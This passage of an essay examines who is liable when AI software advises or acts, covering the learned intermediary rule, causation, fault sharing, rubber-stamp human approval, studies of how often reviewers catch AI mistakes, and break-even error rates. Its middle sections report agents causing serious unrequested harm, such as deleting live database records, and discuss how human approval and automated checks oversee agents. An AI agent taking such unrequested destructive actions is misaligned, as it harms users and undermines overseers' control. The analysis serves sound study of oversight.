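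The rule protects a manufacturer only if its warning is adequate, meaning clear and strong enough for doctors to weigh the risks. Advertising can make an otherwise adequate warning ineffective. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the label on an antibiotic warned of a fatal blood disease, but the company had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors prescribed it for minor complaints. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company liable despite the prescribing doctor's own negligence, because careless prescribing was a foreseeable result of the promotion.

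A patient must also prove that a better warning would have made a difference, usually by changing what the doctor prescribed. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that patients can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

Lawyers for AI developers have a strong incentive to ask courts to extend this rule to software that advises professionals, but the rule fits such software imperfectly. A drug label gives the doctor a general fact, such as the danger of metformin in kidney failure, and she applies it to her patient. The software applies the general fact to the patient itself, and the mistake occurs in that step. Its developer cannot warn her that a particular recommendation is wrong, because if it could identify the wrong ones, it would correct them. It can warn her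 about kinds of failure ("does not read scanned documents") and show the warning at the point where she decides.

Whether a warning is enough depends on whether the professional can check the AI's output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who has been warned that chatbots invent cases can look one up in a minute, so the warning gives her most of what she needs. A doctor who receives a risk score calculated from 200 variables has no comparable way to check it. The learned intermediary rule therefore works fairly well for legal citations but badly for risk scores of this kind.

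The rule does not apply if no professional exercises judgment. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave a baby an oral polio vaccine without any doctor considering whether the child should have it, and the child developed polio. The federal appeals court held that the manufacturer, which knew clinics gave the vaccine this way, had to make sure a warning reached the family. The Restatement's later volume on product liability makes this a general exception for cases where health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk. The reasoning behind that exception covers software that sends prescription renewals to the pharmacy by itself, and may also cover software whose recommendations a doctor approves at ten a minute.

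### When the AI system makes the choice

If no doctor makes the decision, a defendant might argue that the AI system itself was the independent decision-maker. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered this argument under English law in its legal statement of July 2026, along with the more familiar case of a criminal who misuses the system.

For misuse, the taskforce compared the developer to a knife manufacturer. As Freshfields reports the analogy, the manufacturer presumably knows that somebody may use one of its knives in a crime, but the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented it. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for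 liability. This is close to Hart and Honoré's view, since the criminal knowingly exploits what he has been given.

The taskforce thought the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Such acts are more like human decisions than a knife is, which might suggest that they also break the chain of causation. But an AI system has no legal personality, so a victim cannot sue it as they could, at least in theory, sue a criminal, which helps explain the taskforce's view. Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers of narrowly targeted applications are more exposed to liability than developers of general-purpose models, who will mostly not be liable for unforeseeable uses.

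Much then depends on what must be foreseeable. As in Singapore, British courts require the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable type of injury from an unattended lamp. Colorado courts take a similar view, according to Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026).

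Suppose the clinic's software merges the records of two patients with the same name and sends one of them the other's dose. An overdose is a foreseeable type of harm from careless prescribing software, even if nobody predicted the merger. If the software instead posts a patient's medical history on a public website while comparing drug prices, the loss of privacy is a different type of harm, and the fact that overdoses were foreseeable does not help that patient's case.

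The taskforce's exception, at least as the law firms quote it, covers unforeseeable kinds of *act*, while *Hughes* is about kinds of *harm*. Read literally, the exception would give the developer an argument in the merged-records case, because merging records might be a kind of act nobody foresaw. An English court would probably follow *Hughes*, because otherwise the more strangely a system behaved, the better protected its developer would be from liability, even when the injury was ordinary.

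California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this problem. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute expressly leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the developer in the metformin case could still argue that the doctor was at fault. It creates no new duty and does not make anyone liable without fault, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other ground of claim.

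### Dividing the loss

If neither the doctor's carelessness nor the software's autonomy breaks the chain of causation, a court may have several careless parties before it. Suppose the patient's lactic acidosis costs her $400,000, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer for failing to test the software on scanned letters, 30% to the clinic for giving the doctor too little time, and 30% to the doctor. The developer's share is $160,000, and the clinic's and the doctor's are $120,000 each.

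The patient may be at fault too. If the hospital told her to stop taking metformin and she kept taking it, a jury might put 10% of the fault on her, leaving $360,000 for the others to pay. This is called contributory negligence in England and comparative negligence in most of the United States, and the rules vary enough to change who bears the loss.

| Place | If the claimant was partly at fault | If one defendant cannot pay |
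|---|---|---|
| England | The court reduces her damages, but never to nothing | She can recover the whole sum from any other liable defendant |
| California | The court reduces her damages by her percentage of fault | The others cover her economic losses, such as medical bills, but not that defendant's share of her pain and suffering |
| Colorado | The same reduction, but she gets nothing if her fault equals or exceeds the defendants' combined fault | She usually loses that defendant's share |
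| Maryland | She usually gets nothing | She can recover the whole sum from any other liable defendant |

The UK taskforce saw no reason why contributory negligence should not apply to AI. Pinsent Masons quotes its examples of a user who ignores the system's instructions and warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. Mishcon de Reya (2026) reports another example, a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Unlike these users, the metformin patient did not use the system herself, so her damages should not fall because her doctor ignored a warning. The doctor's carelessness affects how the defendants divide the damages between them.

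The taskforce also noted that English law may relax the usual test of causation when several parties' breaches each contributed to one injury but no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it. A court may then accept proof that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. This could help a patient if three hospital systems each slightly delayed treatment and nobody could show that any one delay made the difference.

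### Approval in name only

Some approvers, unlike the doctor discussed so far, have no real chance to refuse. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had flagged the claims because the diagnosis did not match a list of approved tests and procedures. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests. Whether or not the individual denials were justified, 1.2 seconds is too little time to review a medical file.

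The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA would owe her none for a decision it had not made, and the bank did not know how the score worked.

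Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling two weeks later to software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The employment service argued that its advisers had the final word. The judges sent the case back for findings on how far the software's result determined what the advisers did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court held that a person who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. None of these cases concerned negligence, and GDPR rights do not determine who is liable for an injury such as lactic acidosis. But the judges in these cases looked at how much influence the software had and gave little weight to the title of the person who signed.

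American disputes over Colossus, a program that insurers began using widely in the late 1990s to value injury claims, went in a similar direction. The program applied fixed rules and did not learn, and insurers called it advisory because their claims adjusters could depart from its figures. In Colorado Lawyer, the trial attorney Rick Wagner writes that litigation and regulatory investigations showed it often worked as an anchor, putting heavy pressure on settlements even where a person nominally reviewed them. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of Colossus and reached a multistate settlement with the company.

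Wagner distinguishes assistance from substitution. Software assists someone who understands its limits and can question and override it. It substitutes for her once workload or performance targets make it impractical to disagree, whatever the policy manual calls it. He imagines an insurer whose adjusters may ignore an AI system's warning flag only if they write a justification, while managers grade them on speed. Wagner would treat the resulting delays as the insurer's own conduct. This follows from the ordinary test, since anyone who sets such targets can foresee what the adjusters will do, though the argument also suits Wagner's clients as a personal injury lawyer. The Colossus disputes he cites were with insurers, so they are better evidence that a deployer cannot escape liability by blaming advisory software than that the software's developer is liable.

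### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how such approvers can take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Botero Arcila (2023) raises the same problem in *AI Liability in Europe*, asking whether a human resources employee who supervises a discriminatory AI tool should compensate the victim, or whether her employer or the developer should.

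After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She could have braked, and she was allegedly watching a television show on her phone. But Uber had designed a job that people are bad at, in which one person had to watch a car drive itself for hours.

If software that sends renewals by itself attracts strict liability and software that waits for a click does not, a company can avoid strict liability by hiring someone to click. A doctor paid $150 an hour who approves 600 renewals in that time costs the company 25 cents a renewal. She has six seconds for each, which is too little time to open a scanned letter. Her approval hardly makes the patient safer, but it lets the company blame her if something goes wrong. California's AB 316 could add to the incentive,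 because it stops companies from blaming the AI in their defence but allows evidence of the doctor's comparative fault.

One reply is that blaming the approver often saves the company no money. In England and the United States, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a clinic that employs the doctor pays her share of the damages anyway. She may still lose her licence, which is a large part of what worries Elish. The reply also doesn't cover developers whose software is approved by somebody else's doctor, or telehealth companies that use independent contractors, because they could save money by keeping a powerless approver.

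A better reply is that courts should give an approval weight only to the extent that the person giving it could review the case and refuse. If the doctor had the relevant documents, time to read them and the freedom to refuse, she should bear some of the responsibility for her mistakes. If she had six seconds, a court should treat the renewal as automatic and assign most of her share to whoever set the pace. *SCHUFA* and Wagner's account of Colossus both support this approach. It would be hard to prove how carefully she reviewed the renewals. If she refuses one in a thousand, she may not be paying attention, or the software may be very good, and a court couldn't tell which from her refusal rate alone. A company could find out by planting errors and counting how many she stops, and one that never tried would have a weak basis for calling her a safeguard.

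The incentive to add a human approver is also weaker if the law requires reasonable care from both systems that act and systems that advise. Adding an approver then helps the defendant only to the extent that it makes the patient safer. The loophole arises when a much harsher rule applies to actions no human has approved, and anyone who proposes such a rule needs to define what counts as approval.

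### Shared liability and new liability

Removing a real reviewer usually raises the developer's bill a great deal even under the same legal rule, so the increase is easily mistaken for a stricter rule. In the earlier example, a jury split $400,000 between the developer (40%), the clinic (30%) and the doctor (30%). If that software makes 100 dangerous errors a year and only advises, and doctors stop 60 of them, the other 40 injure patients at a total cost of $16 million. The developer pays $6.4 million of that.

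Now suppose the software acts and all 100 errors reach patients, for a total of $40 million. If the developer and the clinic share it in their old proportion of four to three, the developer pays about $22.9 million, which is $16.5 million more than before. Only about $2.7 million of that increase comes from taking over part of the doctors' share for the original 40 injuries. The remaining $13.7 million or so is the developer's share for the 60 injuries that the doctors used to prevent. If the doctors had prevented none, removing them would add no injuries, and the only change would be that two parties split the total instead of three.

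Removing the human decision does create some new liability. A developer that might have escaped liability because a fully informed doctor overrode the evidence loses that defense, and a supplier that could have relied on a learned intermediary to warn patients may have to warn them directly. These changes affect a minority of cases, because most careless approvals never broke the chain of causation. For physical injury, then, removing the person mainly concentrates liability that the parties already shared.

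The patient may even find it easier to collect if the software acted alone, because no share of the damages would depend on a doctor's ability to pay. In the advising version, a patient in Colorado usually loses the doctor's 30%, or $120,000, if the doctor has no insurance and no money.

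## How often people catch an AI system's mistakes

A doctor's signature protects the metformin patient only if the doctor refuses to sign when the software is wrong. Knowing how often doctors in that position notice the mistake helps a court decide whether to give the doctor's approval any weight.

Reviewers can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the software's wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. Suppose the clinic's software recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 20 are dangerous, and two doctors review the same list and refuse 30 each. The first doctor stops 18 of the dangerous renewals, a catch rate of 90%. The second stops only 2, a catch rate of 10%, and turns away 28 patients who should have had their tablets. Both doctors approved 97% of the requests, and they would look equally careful in the clinic's records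 because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, despite other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the metformin renewal, the doctor makes both errors by following a wrong recommendation and failing to look for a letter the software never mentioned.

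### Approving an agent's actions

The AI company Anthropic makes a programming agent, Claude Code, that by default used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of those prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

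This is a true catch rate, since Anthropic knew which command was bad. Developers may do better in ordinary work, though, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. Anthropic was also making the case for the product the article announces, "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of clicking "OK" but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

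In Anthropic's records of real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The gap suggests that users read the plans. It does not show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something else built.

Anyone who reads the prompt can see a dangerous command, but many defects are not visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.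 In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The missed kidney letter is a silent defect too. The renewal on the doctor's screen looks just like the forty before it.

### Judging an AI system's answers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment on automation bias, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 American adults from an online panel to each check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether anyone who flagged a mistake also had to supply the correct figure, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

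People accepted more wrong figures when flagging one meant extra work. A bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching more mistakes than enthusiasts. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey.

The finding about effort probably applies to doctors too, though their work is very different from that of crowd workers reading emissions tables. If approving a renewal takes one click and refusing it means writing an explanation and phoning the patient, a clinic should expect fewer refusals. Wagner's hypothetical insurer discourages disagreement in the same way by requiring written justifications.

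*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Each participant decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

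In the main result, cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, meaning that they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. These percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

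Even so, the results don't show that cadets catch 92% of an AI system's errors, because some of the people who seemed to resist wrong advice had probably been wrong from the start. If a participant's first answer was already wrong, the wrong advice agreed with it, so they had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, which came without advice, the public got 52% right, barely better than chance, and the cadets got 77%.

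The figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45% of rounds, which would make it far more common than carelessly accepting wrong advice. But the researchers counted everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy for distrust of algorithms.

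Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about as often in both cases. Cadets learn about AI and military technology in their course, and this training may have helped. But they were also better at the task and took the survey three years after the public did.

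Doctors also follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The percentage matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

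On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the AI did slightly more harm than good at the 25% line, where the estimate affects what happens to the patient's sample. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert who had been on the correct side of the line followed a wrong AI estimate across it. In 29, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

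Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Like the West Point percentages, this is a share of all readings, not only those in which the AI was wrong. It may also be a little too high, because nobody repeated the task without AI, and experts sometimes give different estimates when they see the same image twice.

### Experts doing their own jobs

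Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people who had little reason to care about the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested crowd workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find it, but their evidence was much weaker.

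People paid by the task have a strong incentive to hurry, so some of what researchers call automation bias may just be haste. That is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to a hospital, but a weaker reason to trust hospital staff to catch an AI system's mistakes. Four studies are not many, and Rosbach's pathologists were experienced and doing a routine part of their job. Experts in an experiment also have uninterrupted time and a short list of cases, while the Finnish physicians whom Oravainen and colleagues studied were experts with too much work. Experiments with realistic tasks but unrealistically light workloads will make reviewers look better than they are.

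### AI alone and AI with a reviewer

A reviewer who catches mistakes can still make the results worse if she also rejects enough good recommendations. The largest comparison, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better alone, but the combination beat both when the people were better. Teams tended to lose accuracy when they made decisions and gain when they created content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

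A clinic with very good software may still have good reason to keep its reviewers, even if they lower its accuracy. Suppose the software gets 980 of 1,000 prescription renewals right and the other 20 are dangerous. A doctor stops 10 of the 20 but also refuses 30 sound renewals. There are now 40 mistakes, so accuracy has fallen from 98% to 96%. But 30 patients wait a day or two for tablets they should have had, and 10 avoid a drug that could have put them in hospital. Most people would accept that trade. Accuracy alone is the wrong measure here because it treats a short delay and a dangerous prescription as equally bad.

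Anthropic's figures suggest that adding a person's approval to the automated check would have made almost no difference in that test. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A more attentive person with better information could add more.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users who choose auto mode may differ from those who do not, and because an AI model graded the harm.

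### What makes a review work

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacks. An earlier experiment had suggested that people who questioned a language model could outperform both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the result was probably due in part to participants who already knew facts that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. In medicine it can persist because a doctor may have met the patient or be able to open a document that the software cannot access. But if she sees only the software's summary of the chart, she has no independent information and can catch little beyond surface errors such as misspellings.

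More information does not always help people catch a model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues had people research a model's answers online, and the participants ended up more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment, participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, though not overall.

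People also relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The West Point participants did this, which may be one reason they resisted wrong advice so much better than the people who were approving an agent's commands. Explanations from the AI can make reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. The date and value of the last kidney test would therefore help the doctor more than a fluent paragraph on why the renewal is safe.

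More time per decision helps, but the number of decisions may matter as much. When Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown, the experts made 19 harmful switches, the same number as without it, but the resulting errors were larger, at about 28 percentage points instead of 19. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as the number of prompts grew. A doctor who has a full minute for each renewal may still review them poorly if she has a hundred to do, so her clinic might do better to send her ten difficult ones.

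Catching an AI's mistakes also takes skill. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who mostly confirm AI readings may gradually lose the skill they need to check them. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt "my coding skills are getting rusty". The worry is reasonable, but neither source measured whether skills declined.

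None of these experiments tested whether reviewers had the authority to refuse. Every participant could reject the AI's advice without annoying a manager, missing a target or keeping a patient waiting. Evidence about the pressure to accept such advice comes from disputes such as those over Cigna and Colossus. It suggests that people could catch a smaller share of mistakes at work than in a laboratory.

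### How people supervise agents in practice

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code seem to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

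Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the dangerous command supports the point about approvals. The evidence that interruptions catch mistakes is weaker. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and they also did so when it was too slow or doing too much. Nobody knows how many mistakes they failed to stop. Interrupting also works only if the damage takes time. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but the clinic's software sends a renewal in an instant.

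The same study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), although there is presumably more to get wrong in complex tasks.

These figures come from Anthropic's study of its own product, in which Claude classified the actions from whatever context was visible. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and some customers may have had people check the work later, where Anthropic could not see them. Almost half the actions were software engineering, where people can run the result to see whether it works.

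The 0.8% is only partly reassuring. It comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and even a reversible action can do harm. The clinic can cancel a mistaken metformin renewal at any time before the patient takes the tablets, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

### From 5% to about 90%

These experiments support catch rates from about 5%, for testers who had already answered 50 prompts, to at most about 92%, for cadets who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The equivalent maximum for the public was about 82%. The pathology study does not give a catch rate because it does not separate out all the readings in which the AI was wrong.

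No single number from that range would be a sensible estimate for human review in general. A doctor clicking through her eightieth renewal of the evening is more like the testers. A doctor who opens the chart and decides for herself before looking at the recommendation is closer to the cadets, but her task is harder because the hospital's letter is in another part of the record, while the cadets could see the shape of the aircraft's tail in the picture.

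None of these studies tested whether a working doctor notices dangerous renewals planted among real requests, followed the same professionals for months, or measured how well office staff check an agent's payments and bookings. A pilot like Utah's can count how often physicians agree with the software, but that doesn't show how often they catch its mistakes unless somebody also establishes which recommendations were wrong.

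The experiments also contained far more mistakes than a good system would make. At West Point the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, often enough to keep anyone alert. If renewal software makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 and a doctor reviews 40 requests a day, she will see one about every five working weeks, after hundreds of sound recommendations. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As the software improves, the doctor may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

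## How reliable an acting system must be

Software that replaces doctors has to be far more accurate than the software that advised them if the doctors were catching most of its mistakes, but only about as accurate if they were catching almost none. The calculation below uses hypothetical figures to turn this into a limit on errors.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the advising system's error rate and c the reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so a wrong recommendation gets past her in e(1 − c) of all decisions. She can also do harm by overriding a correct recommendation, for instance by refusing a renewal to a patient who then runs out of tablets and falls ill. Let o be the chance that she does this to any given correct recommendation. Correct recommendations make up 1 − e of the total, so harmful overrides spoil (1 − e)o of all decisions. With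 a reviewer, the harm per decision is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

An acting system with an error rate above this break-even point does more harm than the advising system and its reviewer did together.

Suppose the advising software is wrong 2% of the time and the doctor harmfully overrides 0.1% of its correct recommendations. If she catches 80% of its errors, about 0.5% of decisions go wrong, 0.4% from missed errors and about 0.1% from harmful overrides. To do as well without her, the software would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%, a quarter of what it is now. If she catches only 10% of its errors, the software would only have to reach about 1.9%, which is almost its current rate.

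| Catch rate | Break-even error rate | Override rate above which the reviewer does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The last column applies if the clinic removes the reviewer and leaves the software unchanged. Patients then suffer the errors she used to catch, which are a fraction ec of all decisions, and avoid her harmful overrides. Removing her reduces harm if o is greater than ec/(1 − e).

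The formula treats a harmful override as equal in harm to an error the doctor misses. The doctor in the earlier example stopped 10 of 20 dangerous renewals but also refused 30 of the 980 sound ones. Her override rate is about 3%, well above the 1% in the table, so if both kinds of error count equally, the clinic should remove her. But removing her would reduce harm only if the average delay she caused were more than a third as bad as a dangerous renewal. A clinic can allow for this by multiplying o by the harm of an override relative to a missed error before using the formula.

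A useful reviewer can become harmful as a system improves, even if she treats correct recommendations just as she did before. If the software improves until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the doctor may rarely see mistakes and catch 40% of them instead of 80%. She would then do more harm than good if she harmfully overrode more than 0.08% of correct recommendations, and she still overrides 0.1%. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) reaches a related result with an economic model in which an expert can pay to check an AI system's output, though imperfectly. In the model, checking is no longer worth its cost once the technology is accurate enough. The paper also finds that better technology can backfire, because experts may stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

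### Longer tasks and reversible mistakes

The limit applies to one decision, but an agent may make dozens in a task. If each of ten steps has a 0.5% chance of a harmful error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. To keep the risk for the whole task to 0.5%, the error rate at each step must be about 0.05%. But errors in a long task often aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeated exposure, where more steps give more chances to fail, from a cascade, where one error causes several later ones. An agent that picks the wrong patient's chart at the first step will probably get every later step wrong too.

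The same work cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human help a system needs. That presumably depends largely on whether the system can tell which cases to hand over.

An acting system can be allowed a higher error rate if somebody can undo its mistakes in time. Suppose the pharmacy holds every automatic renewal for a day while a nurse checks a list of unusual ones, and this stops 75% of the software's errors before anyone takes a tablet. Only a quarter of the errors would then do harm, so a system with an error rate of about 2% would do no more damage than the old pair did at 0.5%.

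But the clinic can count only the rescues it has added. If the pharmacist was already stopping 75% of the mistakes that got past the doctor, those mistakes did less harm than the formula assumed, and the limit stays at 0.5%. If the pharmacist was stopping 50% of them and the new arrangement stops 75%, the limit is 1%.

Restoring a system may also leave some of the damage in place. A company can restore a database that its agent deleted, but customers who left during the outage may not come back.

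But the limit must be lower if the acting system's errors are worse than the ones the reviewer used to miss. They probably will be, because people notice glaring mistakes more easily than subtle ones. A tired doctor might miss a dose slightly too high for the patient's kidneys, but she would probably stop one ten times too high, and without her both go through. If the average error now does twice as much harm, the 0.5% limit falls to 0.25%.

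### Volume and identical errors

An acting system can also do more harm in total while making fewer mistakes per decision. Suppose a clinic renews 10,000 prescriptions a year with a reviewer, and 0.5% of them, or 50, cause harm. Software that renews prescriptions without a reviewer and causes harm in 0.4% of cases would reduce that to 40. But automatic renewals cost almost nothing, so the clinic takes on more patients and soon issues 20,000 a year, 80 of which cause harm.

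Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the extra 10,000 requests. If other clinics would have handled them as the first one used to, 50 of those patients would have been harmed anyway, and the total falls from 100 to 80. If the patients would otherwise have seen a doctor and had a blood test, nearly all of the 40 extra injuries are new. If they would have gone without their tablets, the software has added some risk but also a good deal of treatment, and a fair comparison has to include both. Similarly, an office agent that pays the invoices a bookkeeper used to pay replaces her mistakes with its own, while one that sends 500 speculative purchase offers a day, which no employee would have sent, creates a new risk.

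Copies of one program make the same mistake everywhere. If a thousand clinics each harm ten patients a year, they injure 10,000 people in total, and that number changes little from year to year. Software with a one-in-ten chance each year of receiving a faulty update that harms 100,000 people also injures 10,000 a year on average. In most years its record looks perfect. In a year with a faulty update, the hospitals fill up, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate everybody.

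One advantage of identical errors is that a single correction fixes them all, whereas doctors have to be corrected one by one. If the 100,000 injuries would have been spread evenly over a year and the developer finds and fixes the fault within a week, about 2,000 people are harmed. So when software has many copies, how quickly somebody notices a fault can matter as much as the average error rate.

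The threat of paying damages restrains developers less when the worst possible harm exceeds what they could pay. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model this problem for partly autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from making products too autonomous, and that this can benefit society even if it reduces some research and development. The extra liability does not fully solve the problem when the relevant research specifically targets the extreme risk.

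### The Hand formula

The break-even rate shows whether switching to software that acts increases harm. Negligence also depends on the cost of preventing that harm, and the best-known American account of this comes from a court case about a sunken barge.

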